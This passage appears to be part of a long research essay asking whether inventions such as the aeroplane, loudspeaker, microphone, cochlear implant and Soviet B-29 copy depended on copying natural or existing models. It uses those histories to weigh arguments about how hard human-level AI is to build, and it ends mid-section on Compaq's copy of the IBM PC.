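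Kokotajlo guessed this before he had any data. Halfway through a first draft, he looked up the Flyer's engine and found that it was close to bird muscle. He then hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect figures for other engines, focusing on the period before 1910. The resulting graph shows engines improving steadily, with the first flight at about the point where they match birds.

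The data have several gaps, most of which Kokotajlo lists himself. Nanjajjar couldn't find the power or weight of many engines. Most of the weights recorded for steam engines were for whole locomotives, and Kokotajlo guessed that the engine made up about half. The figure for birds comes from one species, though he thinks the overall picture would be much the same if its muscles were twice or half as powerful.

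Figures from the time support the general idea. When Chanute introduced Wilbur's lecture in 1901, he said that the lightest steam engine 15 years earlier had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower. The Flyer's engine gave 12 horsepower once it had warmed up. A steam engine of that power in 1886 would have weighed 720 pounds, almost as much as the whole Flyer with its pilot.

The Flyer had little power to spare, either. The Wrights' 1902 glider produced about seven pounds of lift for each pound of drag. If the Flyer did the same, it needed about 107 pounds of thrust, which takes about 9 horsepower at 31 miles per hour. The propellers lost a third of the engine's power, so the engine had to supply about 13 horsepower. This is a rough estimate, and flying close to the ground gave the Flyer some extra lift, but a much weaker engine would not have been enough.

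The same figures are less kind to the idea that flight was waiting for the engine right up to 1903. Chanute said that by 1901 there were steam engines weighing 10 pounds per horsepower and petrol engines weighing between 12½ and 15. The Wrights planned for an engine of no more than 200 pounds. If theirs weighed that much, it came to about 17 pounds per horsepower, which was worse than the best engines of two years earlier. Wilbur also mentioned an 8,000-pound machine, evidently the one that Hiram Maxim tested in 1894, that had enough power to lift itself off the ground but failed because nobody could balance or steer it. (The printed lecture gives the date as 1884, but adds that nearly eight years had passed.)

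So about nine years passed between an engine that could lift a machine and a machine that people could fly. That is compatible with Kokotajlo's claim, which was only about the decade. But someone in 1894 who used engines to forecast the date might have expected success almost at once. The delay would probably have been longer without the Wrights, since Culick says only they recognised how much of the control problem remained.

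Kokotajlo replies that more power would eventually have made the other problems easier. He suggested that with engines 100 times as powerful for their weight, somebody could have flown a crude U-shaped craft with a low centre of gravity and a rotor on each tip. He later admitted that this example was wrong, because a low centre of gravity doesn't keep such a craft upright. Gravity acts at the centre of gravity, so it can't turn the craft around that point. When the craft tilts, the rotors tilt with it and push it sideways. Rocket designers call this mistake the pendulum rocket fallacy. Some early aeroplane builders made a similar mistake. According to the Wrights, these builders hung the weight far below the wings, expecting it to settle at the lowest point, but it swung back and forth like a pendulum.

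The mistake doesn't refute the general claim, since more power does give a designer more options. But the example was supposed to show that power could replace insight, and the machine in it lacked a way to stay upright, as Maxim's had. Kokotajlo himself calls flight weak evidence about AI and says he would like to know whether it is typical. He uses it mainly to argue that the brain's complexity tells us little about how hard AI is to build. Fusion power looks like a less encouraging case. Physicists have long known roughly what temperature and pressure they need, but have spent decades trying to control the hot gas.

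### Explaining birds afterwards

In 1901 Wilbur Wright said that nobody definitely knew what keeps a soaring bird up, although he was almost certain that it was rising air. In January 1905, more than a year after the first powered flights, he still didn't know how much power a flapping bird uses. *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1905) goes back to Cayley's calculations about the crow. Wilbur supposed that a crow travels 12 feet with each wingbeat and would sink one foot for every eight it travelled if it stopped flapping, so each beat has to raise the bird by 18 inches. If its wing tips moved up and down by less than 22 to 24 inches, he reasoned, the crow must be flying on less power than any machine could. He couldn't finish the calculation because he didn't know the wingspan of a crow. He told Chanute that he and Orville intended to study bird flight carefully when they had the chance.

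In April 1905, Wilbur Wright wrote again to ask whether birds strike the air with the tops of their wings on the upstroke, since he had supposed that the pressure always stayed underneath. Chanute (1905), in *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*, could offer only his own idea. The Wrights had already flown in a complete circle by then, but two of the best-informed people in aviation were still exchanging opinions about how a bird's wing works on the upstroke.

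The basic explanation of how flapping pushes a bird forward came a few years later, when Richard Knoller in 1909 and Albert Betz in 1912 applied ideas about fixed wings to wings that move up and down. When a wing moves down as well as forward, it meets the air as though the wind were coming from slightly below. Lift acts at right angles to that wind, so it tilts forward, and part of it becomes thrust.

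Insect flight took much longer to explain. Calculations that treated insect wings like those of a small aeroplane gave too little lift to keep many insects in the air. In 1996 Charles Ellington and colleagues at Cambridge showed that a hawkmoth gets extra lift from a swirl of air that forms along the front edge of each wing during the downstroke.

Researchers still lack a complete theory of flapping flight. Kokotajlo quotes a history of flapping aircraft that calls such a theory "an outstanding problem". The airflow around a flapping wing changes throughout each stroke, and the wing bends as it moves, so a single lift coefficient can't describe the wing's lift. Aeroplane designers could ignore these complications because aeroplane wings don't flap.

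### Four uses of the same story

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig argue in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* that inventors had to stop imitating birds. They say artificial flight succeeded when the Wrights and others turned to wind tunnels and aerodynamics instead. The wind tunnel did give the Wrights the numbers for their wings and propellers. But Cayley had made the important break with imitation a century earlier, and in 1900 Wilbur was still comparing his ideas about balance with what buzzards do. It would be more accurate to say that inventors stopped copying how birds look and move but kept using them as a source of ideas to test.

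David Marr wrote in *Vision* (1982) that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons is like trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers. People have to understand aerodynamics before the feathers make sense. Marr's advice was about explaining birds rather than building aeroplanes, and it fits well with how people came to explain birds. Knoller and Betz understood flapping by starting from the theory of wings, and Orville's remark about the magician makes much the same point. But the Wrights didn't wait for the theory. They had good measurements of lift and drag and a great deal of practice, but no proper account of stability.

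The AI researcher Dileep George disagrees with Russell and Norvig. He argues that people who tried to fly while ignoring birds might have ended up with a catapult. A catapult sends heavy objects through the air, so it would meet a carelessly described goal. Birds show that it is possible to stay in the air, under control, without enormous power.

The Wrights used birds in this way. In a legal statement from 1909, Wilbur said that people treated human flight as the standard of impossibility, but that he and Orville thought it reasonable to try because so many kinds of animal flew every day. He had also told Chanute that buzzards prove the value of skill and show that motors are partly unnecessary. Maxim's machine, which had plenty of power but no adequate way to steer, was perhaps the closest thing in real history to George's catapult. Maxim knew about birds as well as anyone, but he couldn't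 tell from their example which of their abilities he ought to worry about.

Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, object to the saying that engineers don't study birds to build better planes. Their first reply is that the pioneers of aviation did study birds. This is true, and Lilienthal's curved wings are an example. But it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because we can't tell from the historical record whether the Wrights would have failed without observing buzzards, and most of the Flyer's design came from other sources.

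Their other reply is more persuasive. Aeroplanes beat birds at speed, range and carrying cargo, but aeronautical engineers have never had to match everything a bird can do. Zador and colleagues argue that engineers who wanted a machine that could fly through dense forest and settle gently on a branch would be wise to pay very close attention to how birds do it. Many AI researchers do want to match human intelligence, so the argument applies to them.

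There are other reasons to doubt that intelligence will follow the same course. Flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, whereas intelligence like ours evolved only once, which suggests that flight may be easier to discover. Nobody has an equation for intelligence with a few quantities that a designer can measure and trade off against each other, as the Wrights could with speed and wing area. But the Wrights needed more than the lift equation to get into the air, and they flew without a correct theory of stability, so inventors evidently don't need a complete set of principles.

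How much the missing principles matter depends on what people want the machine to do. Airlines accept aircraft that need a long runway because their customers want to cross oceans. A company that wants an AI only to write software may accept an equally limited machine. Building a machine that can do whatever a person can do is a harder task than the Wrights set themselves, since they only needed the Flyer to carry one person, under control, and land without breaking.

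## Do loudspeakers, microphones and other devices tell the same story?

Loudspeakers and microphones come from the same list as the aeroplane, but they are better evidence in one respect, because we can compare them with the copies of biology they replaced. Inventors spent more than a century building machines with artificial lungs, mouths and tongues, and early telephone makers modelled their instruments on the ear.

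### Machines with tongues and lips

By the middle of the eighteenth century, before anyone had built a machine that could talk, anatomists knew that the lungs push air past the vocal folds, that the folds vibrate, and that the mouth shapes the resulting sound. Gordon Ramsay's *Mechanical Speech Synthesis in Early Talking Automata* treats the talking machines that followed as forerunners of modern theories of speech.

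In 1777 the mathematician Leonhard Euler proposed a competition to make organ pipes that could imitate the vowels. Christian Gottlieb Kratzenstein, a professor in Copenhagen, won it with five tubes he had shaped by trial and error. Ramsay notes that none of them looked anything like a vocal tract.

Wolfgang von Kempelen, who worked on the problem for 20 years, copied the body more closely. His machine had bellows for lungs, a vibrating reed for the vocal folds and a flared tube for a mouth. The operator squeezed the bellows with the right elbow, worked levers with the right hand and shaped the vowels with the left hand, which was partly inside the mouth tube. A small extra bellows supplied the puff of air for sounds such as *p*. According to Ramsay, a skilled operator can make modern reconstructions speak whole sentences intelligibly, though not naturally. But the machine had no tongue, and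 the operator shaped much of the sound by hand.

Joseph Faber, an Austrian who had built a replica of Kempelen's machine, replaced the hand with a model of the whole vocal tract. His Euphonia, which he first showed in 1841, had a pivoting tongue, a moving jaw, rubber lips and six metal blocks that changed the shape of the throat. Each of its 14 keys moved several of these parts together. Faber asked audiences for a sentence in any language and played it on the keyboard, reportedly with a German accent. According to Ramsay, the machine also sang "God Save the Queen" in London in 1846.

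The physicist Joseph Henry helped investigate whether the Euphonia was a fraud when Faber exhibited it in Philadelphia in December 1845. He became one of Faber's chief supporters, according to Princeton University's *The Greatest Invention of Modern Times and More* (2017). CAPS's *Not Mr. Edison's Talking Machine*, an article for phonograph collectors, reports that Henry also considered putting a Euphonia at each end of a telegraph line. Someone would have had to translate the caller's words into keystrokes, and every caller would have had the same voice, which witnesses described as hoarse and sepulchral. The telephone avoided both problems by sending the shape of the sound wave.

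### One curve instead of many organs

Philipp Reis, a schoolteacher near Frankfurt, explained this idea in an 1861 paper, which the physicist Silvanus Thompson printed in English in *Philipp Reis; Inventor of the Telephone* (1883). Reis had long wanted to send speech by electricity, but he couldn't see how one instrument could reproduce the combined action of all the organs of speech. He made progress when he asked instead how the ear perceives several sounds at once.

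An eardrum can only move in and out as the air pressure changes, so a single curve of pressure over time describes everything that reaches it, however many voices and instruments are sounding. The effects of overlapping sounds add up. If one sound raises the pressure by 3 units and another lowers it by 1 at the same instant, the eardrum receives a rise of 2. Reis concluded that any device that reproduced the curve would give a listener the same impression as the original sounds.

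A modern loudspeaker does this with a coil of wire attached to a cone. An amplifier sends the coil a current that follows the curve. Because the coil sits in a magnetic field, the current pushes it back and forth, and the cone pushes the air. The same cone can reproduce a voice, a violin or a slammed door. Ramsay writes that after Edison invented the phonograph in 1877, attention moved from simulating the vocal tract to reproducing the speech signal.

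A loudspeaker, though, replaces only the last step in speaking, which is moving the air. It needs a signal, and for decades the only good source was a recording of somebody talking. Faber could make his machine produce a sentence that nobody had ever spoken, which was impossible with a phonograph.

### Buzz, hiss and filters

Homer Dudley, an engineer at Bell Labs, found a way to produce the speech signal without a mouth. In *The Carrier Nature of Speech* (1940), he compared a person talking to a radio transmitter. The mouth's movements carry the message, but they occur at about the rate of syllables, which is too slow to hear. The vocal cords supply an audible sound, and the movements modify it, much as a radio programme modifies a station's carrier wave.

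Dudley's vocoder had two halves. The first measured the voice's pitch and its strength in ten frequency bands, and determined whether each sound was voiced, like the *z* in "zoo", or unvoiced, like the *s* in "Sue". The second started with a buzz for voiced sounds or a hiss for unvoiced ones, passed it through ten matching filters, and added the results. The first half's measurements took up much less of a telephone line's capacity than the original speech, according to *Dudley's Channel Vocoder*, a page from Stanford University's computer music centre. The reconstructed voice had an "unpleasant electrical accent".

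Bell Labs also built the Voder, a version with manual controls, and demonstrated it at the World's Fairs in New York and San Francisco in 1939. The operator used ten fingers for the filters, a foot pedal for pitch and a wrist bar to switch between buzz and hiss. CCRMA says learning to produce intelligible speech took about a year. The Voder was a talking keyboard instrument like the Euphonia, but it had no tongue, jaw or lips.

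Linear prediction, which researchers in Japan and the United States developed in the late 1960s, expresses the same separation as an equation. Digital sound is a list of pressure measurements, called samples. The method estimates each sample from the *p* samples before it:

s(n) = a₁ × s(n−1) + a₂ × s(n−2) + … + aₚ × s(n−p) + e(n)

Here s(n) is the current sample, and e(n) is the part of it that can't be predicted from the earlier samples. The weights a₁ to aₚ represent the resonances of the vocal tract, and e(n) represents the buzz or hiss that makes the tract resonate.

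Suppose there are just two weights, a₁ = 0.9 and a₂ = −0.81, and a single puff of air sets the first sample to 1. The second sample is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the third is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 × 1 = 0. The next four are about −0.73, −0.66, 0 and 0.53. The sound oscillates and fades, like the ring of a tapped glass. Each cycle takes six samples, so at 8,000 samples a second the frequency is about 1,333 Hz. Ten weights can produce five such resonances, which is enough for recognisable speech if a chip updates the weights every few hundredths of a second. Texas Instruments used this method in Speak & Spell, a talking toy, in 1978.

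The equation still loosely represents a throat, because the same mathematics describes sound travelling through a row of short tubes of different widths. At 8,000 samples a second, each tube is about 2.1 centimetres long, so eight of them cover a typical man's vocal tract, rather like Faber's row of blocks. But the tubes don't have to match anyone's anatomy in detail. Ramsay explains that different shapes can have nearly the same resonances, which is why Kratzenstein's odd-looking tubes worked. An engineer who only wants the sound can use any of these shapes, just as many different sets of neurons can produce a lobster's stomach rhythm.

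Most recent speech synthesisers don't separate the source from the filter. WaveNet, which the AI company DeepMind announced in 2016, still predicted each sample from earlier ones, but with a deep neural network instead of a single weighted sum. Many later systems compress recorded speech into a sequence of numerical codes. One network learns to predict the codes from text, and another turns them back into sound. In 2023 Microsoft's VALL-E used this approach to imitate a voice it hadn't been trained on from a three-second recording.

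These systems have no built-in model of the throat, and they sound far more natural than the vocoder. They need a great deal of recorded speech, about 60,000 hours for VALL-E, all of it produced by human throats. Over two centuries, designers removed nearly all of the anatomy from talking machines. But Dudley could leave out the tongue because he knew what it contributes to speech, so his vocoder relied more on knowledge of the throat than its appearance suggests.

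### An ear carved from oak

One ancestor of the modern microphone looked like an ear, though microphones today don't. The earliest surviving transmitter that Reis made for his telephone is a life-size ear carved from oak. Silvanus Thompson describes a thin membrane in place of the eardrum, with a curved platinum lever attached to represent the hammer, a small bone in the middle ear. When sound moved the membrane, the lever pressed more or less firmly against a metal spring, which changed the current. The Museum for Communication Frankfurt's *The Horse Does Not Eat Cucumber Salad* dates the carved ear to 1860–61 and also identifies the human ear as its prototype.

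Reis's transmitter didn't keep this shape. The last of the ten forms Thompson lists was a square wooden box with a funnel on the side and a membrane across a hole in the lid, though Thompson insisted that it still followed the plan of the ear. Reis's receivers never resembled a throat. The first was a steel knitting needle inside a coil of wire, which Reis mounted on a violin to make the sound louder.

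On 26 October 1861, Reis transmitted melodies about 300 feet to a meeting of the Physical Society of Frankfurt. Speech was harder to transmit. He tested it with nonsense sentences, including one about a horse and cucumber salad, and admitted that vowels came through less clearly than consonants. Deutsches Museum's *Telephone (Transmitter and Receiver), Philipp Reis* also says listeners could understand speech only indistinctly.

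A likely reason is that the contacts were "make and break", as they are described in the Science Museum's *Reis telephone transmitter, 1863*. A current that only switches on and off with each vibration can convey a note's pitch, but it loses most of the shape of the curve, which Reis had identified as the important thing. Thompson argued that the contacts varied the current more smoothly. However, he was writing to prove that Reis had invented the telephone, and he had examined evidence from one of Alexander Graham Bell's commercial rivals.

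In 1874, Bell and the ear specialist Clarence Blake built an instrument that recorded speech using a dead person's middle ear. *Writing sound with a human ear* (Everrett, 2019) describes rebuilding it. Bell and Blake attached a stylus to the ear's bones and mounted the ear on what was probably a microscope stand. When somebody spoke into a mouthpiece, the eardrum vibrated and the stylus traced the wave on a sheet of sooty glass. Bell wanted his deaf pupils to compare traces of their own speech with those of hearing people.

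While working on this, Bell noticed how light the eardrum was compared with the bones it moved. He reasoned that a larger membrane could move a piece of iron in front of an electromagnet. Such movements smoothly change the current in the magnet's coil, so it can follow the whole curve instead of switching on and off. Blake later wrote that their experiments gave Bell "the clue to the telephone".

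This is much better evidence of learning from nature than Wilbur Wright's buzzard, because Bell credited the ear himself and his collaborator agreed. But what he learned was quite limited. He had earlier planned to use a harp of steel rods, each tuned to a different pitch, but abandoned it as too expensive. From the ear he got the idea that a single membrane could replace all the rods. He soon replaced the membrane with a plain iron plate.

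### What a microphone leaves out

In a condenser microphone, a common modern type, a thin conducting sheet faces a fixed plate. Both hold an electric charge, and the voltage between them is proportional to the gap. If there are 200 volts across a gap of 20 micrometres and a loud sound pushes the sheet inwards by 5 nanometres, the gap shrinks by one part in 4,000 and the voltage falls by 0.05 volts. As the pressure rises and falls, the voltage traces Reis's curve.

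The ear goes on to take the curve apart. The bones of the middle ear pass the vibration to the cochlea, a coiled tube of fluid about 35 millimetres long. The flexible strip that runs along it is narrow and stiff near the entrance and wider and looser at the far end, so high notes shake it most near the entrance and low notes shake it most near the far end. Cells with tiny hairs convert the movement into nerve signals, and each nerve fibre responds mainly to a narrow range of frequencies. A standard formula gives the best frequency at each place:

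f = 165.4 × (10^(2.1x) − 0.88)

where f is in hertz and x is the distance from the far end as a fraction of the whole length. The far end responds best to about 20 Hz, the middle to about 1,700 Hz and the entrance to about 20,700 Hz.

Georg von Békésy described the waves that travel along this strip in 1928, half a century after Bell's telephone. Researchers didn't establish until the 1970s and 1980s that some of the hair cells amplify faint sounds. Microphone makers needed none of this knowledge, but their devices didn't separate frequencies or recognise words.

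In *Human and Machine Hearing*, Lyon points out that most machines that process sound remain "deaf", because they extract very little meaning from it. Lyon's remedy is to imitate the ear more faithfully. Since then, speech recognition has improved a lot, mostly through larger neural networks and more recordings. For example, OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, started by dividing sound into 80 frequency bands, spaced to suit human judgements of pitch, and learned the rest from 680,000 hours of audio. Separating the frequencies was evidently useful, but a detailed artificial cochlea wasn't necessary.

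### Replacing an ear

A cochlear implant is a harder test, because its output has to suit a human nerve. It can help people whose hair cells no longer work but whose auditory nerve survives. A microphone outside the head picks up sound, and a processor divides it into frequency bands, usually 12 to 22 of them, and measures the strength of each. A radio link sends the measurements through the skin to a row of electrodes in the cochlea. Electrodes nearer the cochlea's entrance handle higher bands. Each electrode sends the nerve rapid pulses that get stronger as its band gets louder. This is essentially the first half of Dudley's vocoder, connected to a nerve instead of a second set of filters.

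The implant discards most of the detail in a sound. A healthy cochlea has about 3,500 hair cells that send signals to the brain, while an implant has at most a couple of dozen electrodes, and their currents overlap. Yet people can understand speech with surprisingly little detail. In 1995 Robert Shannon and colleagues reduced speech to four bands of noise, and people with normal hearing still understood nearly all of it in a quiet room.

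Adults who lost their hearing after learning to talk can usually follow most of an everyday sentence through a cochlear implant in a quiet place. They typically recognise somewhat more than half of single words spoken without context. Results vary widely, and most users have trouble with background noise and music. Many improve over several months as they get used to the signal. About a million people had received implants by 2022.

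In 2011 Robin Hanson used these devices as evidence that engineers can replace a biological signal processor without reproducing most of its physical detail. Lee's *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation* quotes his argument that engineers need only identify the important signals and how each part turns inputs into outputs, and that 200,000 people with artificial ears proved this every day. Hanson expected someone with one artificial ear and one real ear to be able to tell them apart, but thought the artificial ear performed most of the same practical functions.

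Timothy Lee replied that engineers had known how to turn sound into electrical signals for more than a century. They made artificial ears by working out what an ear has to do and building something very different to do it, not by scanning a natural ear and transferring it to a chip. They had to invent the microphone before they could replace an ear. Lee thought the example was no help with brains because nobody has a comparable specification for the brain. He also accused Hanson of changing his claim. Hanson had earlier suggested that a scan would make detailed understanding unnecessary, but finding the important signals requires a good deal of understanding.

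Lee is right about how engineers made the implant, but he overstates the microphone's role. A microphone produces one voltage, whereas the auditory nerve has thousands of fibres arranged by frequency. When André Djourno and Charles Eyriès stimulated a deaf patient's auditory nerve in Paris in 1957, the patient could hear rhythms but not follow ordinary speech. Implants that gave many users useful speech understanding arrived in the late 1970s and 1980s, about a century after Bell's telephone. Their designers had invented one part of the artificial ear, but they partly reverse-engineered the other, relying on knowledge of where each frequency belongs in the cochlea.

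Hanson is right that the designers of hearing implants could ignore most of the ear's physical detail. But an implant relies on a working brain to make sense of its crude signal, and an artificial brain would not have that help.

As his other example, Lee wrote that even the most powerful computers were unlikely to predict the folded shape of an arbitrary protein within our lifetimes. One commenter objected that his argument applied to the hardest cases and not necessarily to typical ones. Nine years later, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements. It learned from known structures instead of simulating the physics of folding. Its success refutes Lee's forecast, but it doesn't show that simulating a complicated natural system in detail is practical.

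### Muscles, leaves, kidneys and eyes

Hydraulics is one of the best examples on the list. Joseph Bramah patented his hydraulic press in 1795. Pushing a small piston puts a liquid under pressure, and the liquid pushes a larger piston. If the larger piston has 100 times the area, it exerts 100 times the force but moves a hundredth as far. Muscles work differently, by sliding protein filaments past each other, which biologists discovered only in 1954.

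Tyler also observes that solar panels are not much like leaves. Bell Labs demonstrated a practical silicon solar cell in 1954, and good panels now convert more than 20% of the energy in sunlight into electricity, while crops typically store only about 1% of it. But a panel does a much narrower job than a leaf, which makes sugar out of air and water and also grows and maintains itself.

The comparison between water filters and kidneys has a similar problem. Kidneys filter about 180 litres of fluid from the blood every day and return nearly all of it, keeping what the body needs. A dialysis machine is a fairer match. Physiologists had already shown that kidneys filter blood when Willem Kolff built a dialysis machine in the Netherlands in 1943, using cellophane tubing that let waste pass out of the blood. It saved its first patient in 1945. Dialysis still replaces only part of what kidneys do,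 and many patients need drugs to make up for missing hormones.

Tyler is right that people don't tunnel like moles, but according to a well-known account, Marc Brunel got the idea for his tunnelling shield, patented in 1818, from the shipworm, a clam that bores through timber and lines the burrow behind it.

The LessWrong writer who listed aeroplanes and loudspeakers accepted that eyes were an exception. Cameras and eyes both have a lens, an adjustable opening and a light-sensitive surface. They are alike because optics leaves few ways to form a bright, sharp image, and octopuses and vertebrates evolved such eyes separately. Cameras needn't have come from studying eyes. People were projecting images into dark rooms before Johannes Kepler explained in 1604 that the eye forms an image on the retina in much the same way. So a device can resemble an organ without being copied from it. Bell's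 iron plate, by contrast, came from studying an ear but looks nothing like one.

The dates in the last column below depend on how detailed an explanation has to be before it counts as understanding.

| Device and natural counterpart | What engineers borrowed | When the device worked | When people understood the natural mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane and bird | Curved wings and possibly wing twisting | 1903 | Basic theory of flapping in 1909–12, still incomplete |
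| Euphonia and vocal tract | Lungs, vocal folds, tongue, jaw and lips | 1841 | In outline by about 1750, with a full acoustic theory by 1960 |
| Loudspeaker and vocal tract | Nothing | 1870s in telephones, 1920s in its modern form | As above |
| Vocoder and vocal tract | The separation of source from filter | 1930s | As above |
| Telephone transmitter and ear | A membrane that moves a heavier part | 1861 for melodies, 1876 for clear speech | Eardrum and bones in outline before 1861, cochlea from 1928 |
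| Cochlear implant and cochlea | The arrangement of frequencies | 1957 for sound, about 1980 for useful speech | From 1928, with amplification by hair cells in the 1970s and 1980s |
| Hydraulic press and muscle | Nothing | 1790s | 1954 |
| Solar cell and leaf | Nothing | 1954 | Main chemical steps in the 1950s, key structures in the 1980s |
| Dialysis machine and kidney | Filtering blood through a membrane | 1943–45 | Filtration in the 1920s, concentration of urine in the 1950s |
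| Camera and eye | Probably nothing | Projected images before 1604, photographs in the 1820s | Image formation in 1604 |

Engineers borrowed most from biology for the Euphonia, the implant and the dialysis machine. Faber set out to copy the throat. The other two devices have to work with a living body, so their designers had to find out what it needed. Bramah had no similar constraint because his press only had to push.

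### How devices get on the list

The list starts with machines that work and then looks for their natural counterparts, so it leaves out every natural function that no machine has matched. No machine can replace a liver for long, airports still use dogs to search for explosives, and no factory makes a machine that grows from a seed. Suppose inventors had tried to match 50 natural functions without copying nature and had succeeded with 10. Someone who saw only the successes might conclude that inventing always works, although it had failed four times out of five. They also couldn't tell whether copying would have done any better with the other 40.

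The record looks even better when the function is defined after the device exists. A loudspeaker matches a throat if the throat's job is to move air, and a solar panel matches a leaf if the leaf's job is to capture energy. If either job is described more fully, the machine does only part of it.

The list also leaves out some successful copies. In 1978 researchers in California got bacteria to produce human insulin by giving them genes that encoded the natural molecule, and the product went on sale in 1982. Copying worked because a gene is a short sequence that chemists can reproduce and living cells can already use. Faber, by contrast, had to make every part of his artificial mouth himself.

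A fairer sample would start with natural functions, chosen without regard to whether a machine performs them, and would count the failed attempts by both routes. Tyler's devices are not such a sample, because each performs a function that engineers turned out to be able to build a machine for. In 2010, when the LessWrong writer used some of the same examples to argue about AI, nobody yet knew whether engineers could build human-level intelligence.

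## When does having a working model speed up invention?

Engineers built aeroplanes and loudspeakers without copying birds or throats, but that doesn't show how long they would have taken without any natural example. Cannell's processor from the future is about the difference that having an example makes. How much time a specimen saves depends on what engineers can learn from it and how much work that takes.

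### What a specimen is good for

The easiest benefit to get from a working model is knowing that the thing can be done. The Wright brothers didn't have to measure a bird to know that heavier-than-air flight was possible. The human brain shows that intelligence is possible and that it can run on about 20 watts, though engineers may not be able to match that efficiency with the materials they have.

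A specimen also provides a standard to test against. Zador and colleagues propose an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the real animal's. Running the test doesn't require examining the inside of the real animal. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees.

The other benefits do require looking inside the working model. Engineers can copy a component, as Bell did when he took the idea of a single membrane from the ear. They can also rule out designs that are unlike the model, and much of the recent case for studying the brain depends on this. In MIT's *To advance artificial intelligence, reverse-engineer the brain* (2018), the neuroscientist James DiCarlo compares finding the right algorithm to finding a needle in a haystack, and argues that measurements of the brain can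 guide the search. Yamakawa (2021) similarly argues in *The whole brain architecture approach* that there are too many ways of combining learning mechanisms to explore them all, so researchers should stay close to the one architecture they know works.

This advice is good only if the working model is a good one. The LessWrong writer who listed aeroplanes and loudspeakers thought the brain's design was so obviously bad that engineers were unlikely to arrive at anything like it. A later commenter on the same site claimed that the brain uses computation almost as well as possible, and concluded that reverse-engineering it was AI researchers' best option. Evolution tested brains for a very long time, but it selected for ones that could grow from a single cell and run on food, which engineers don't require.

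### A million designs

Suppose a machine involves ten independent design choices with four options each, and only one of the 4^10 = 1,048,576 combinations works. An engineer who tries them in random order, learning from each failure only that the combination doesn't work, will need about 524,000 trials on average. If a working model reveals five of the correct choices, only 4^5 = 1,024 combinations remain, and the average falls to about 500. The model speeds up invention only if working out those five choices from it takes less effort than the roughly 524,000 trials it saves.

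Reading the first choice from the specimen shortens the average search by 393,216 trials, but reading the fifth saves only 1,536 because so few combinations remain. If each reading takes as much effort as 5,000 trials, the engineer should read four choices and find the other six by trial and error. Decoding the whole specimen would waste effort, even though the specimen is enormously useful in this case.

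Trial and error usually works better in real research, because inventors can learn from partial success. If the engineer could test each choice separately, 40 trials would cover every option, and the specimen could save at most 20 of them. Thompson's evolved circuit is an intermediate case. Its 1,800 bits allowed more than 10^541 possible configurations, but the search succeeded after about 205,000 trials because the scoring rewarded circuits that did part of the job.

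Also, more than one design usually works. If 1,000 of the million combinations worked and were scattered at random, an engineer without a specimen would find one after about 1,050 trials.

On the other hand, inventors don't start with a list of the choices they face, and a specimen may reveal an option they would never have thought of. A specimen can also mislead them, because real design choices depend on one another. Flapping suits an animal that has muscles and can't grow a propeller. An inventor who copied flapping from birds and then tried to power it with a steam engine would have ruled out the fixed-wing designs that eventually worked. Inventors can also misread the specimen. If they read five choices from it and each reading has a 90% chance of being right, all five are right only 59% of the time. In the other 41% of cases, none of the remaining 1,024 combinations works.

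Reading a brain takes a lot of work, too. Yamakawa warns that the data are too extensive and complicated for one person to turn into software for a whole brain, and that neuroscientists have described the operating principles of only a few regions. The proposed remedy is to have people who know neuroscience draw a diagram of the brain's circuits, with a hypothesis about what each one computes, and have programmers build software from it. The diagram leaves out the chemistry inside neurons, which would take too much computing power to model, but it is more detailed than a list of large regions such as the hippocampus. Where nobody knows what a circuit does, the people drawing the diagram propose a function that fits its connections. If they guess wrong, the programmers will still have to discover that by trial and error.

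### Copying a bomber

Examples of fast copying are easiest to find among machines that other people designed. In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings at Vladivostok, and the Soviet Union kept them. In June 1945 Stalin ordered an exact copy.

According to Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*, the designer Andrei Tupolev's team dismantled one bomber, kept another on the ground for reference and went on flying the third. They measured and photographed about 105,000 parts. A thousand draughtsmen produced 40,000 detailed drawings, and more than 900 factories and institutes took part. The historian Von Hardesty said in CBS News' *'Piece By Piece'* that design took one year and production another. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) reports that the first copy, called the Tu-4, left the factory in February 1947 and flew on 19 May.

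The Soviet copy of the B-29 first flew 23 months after Stalin ordered it. Boeing had flown the original in September 1942, just over two and a half years after the US Army asked for designs. By this measure, having a finished bomber to dismantle saved less than a year. The comparison slightly understates the Soviet team's speed, because its first aircraft came off a production line, whereas Boeing's was a prototype.

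It would be more useful to know how long Soviet engineers would have needed to design an equivalent bomber themselves, but Stalin cancelled Tupolev's own project to make way for the copy, so we can't find out. Tupolev thought his design could beat the B-29 on range and payload, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the project was behind schedule and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment.

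Stalin insisted on an exact copy of the B-29 because one change would lead to others. Exact copying is sensible for people who don't know how all of a machine's parts affect one another, but it requires the same materials. The B-29's standard aluminium skin was 1/16 of an inch (1.5875 millimetres) thick, which Soviet factories couldn't make because they worked in metric sizes. Using 1.8-millimetre sheet instead would have made that skin 13% heavier. The engineers had to work out how strong each aluminium part needed to be, and they chose thicknesses between 0.8 and 1.8 millimetres. The finished copy, the Tu-4, weighed only about 1% more than a B-29.

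The Soviet team also replaced the bomber's engines and guns. Soviet factories couldn't make tyres big enough, so agents bought some on the war surplus market in the West. The team had to understand the bomber best where they couldn't copy it. Elsewhere they could copy without understanding, and sometimes they copied details for no engineering reason, including a repair patch on the fuselage. Leonid Kerber, who worked on the project, said that such details protected them from being accused of disobeying Stalin.

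Soviet engineers could do all this because they already built aircraft. They knew what an altimeter was when they took one out of the instrument panel. They had manuals from the bombers, and their factories had built engines under licence from Wright, the American company that made the B-29's engines. The remote-control system for aiming the guns used parts that Soviet industry had never made, but the team copied that too.

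### Copying a chip without looking at it

When Compaq copied the IBM PC in 1982, it could buy most of the parts. PBS's *The Television Program Transcripts* explains that IBM had used a standard Intel processor and other components from outside suppliers. The only important part that was IBM's own was the BIOS, a program stored on a chip that connected the computer's hardware to its software. IBM had printed the code in a manual, but it held the copyright and sued companies that copied it directly.

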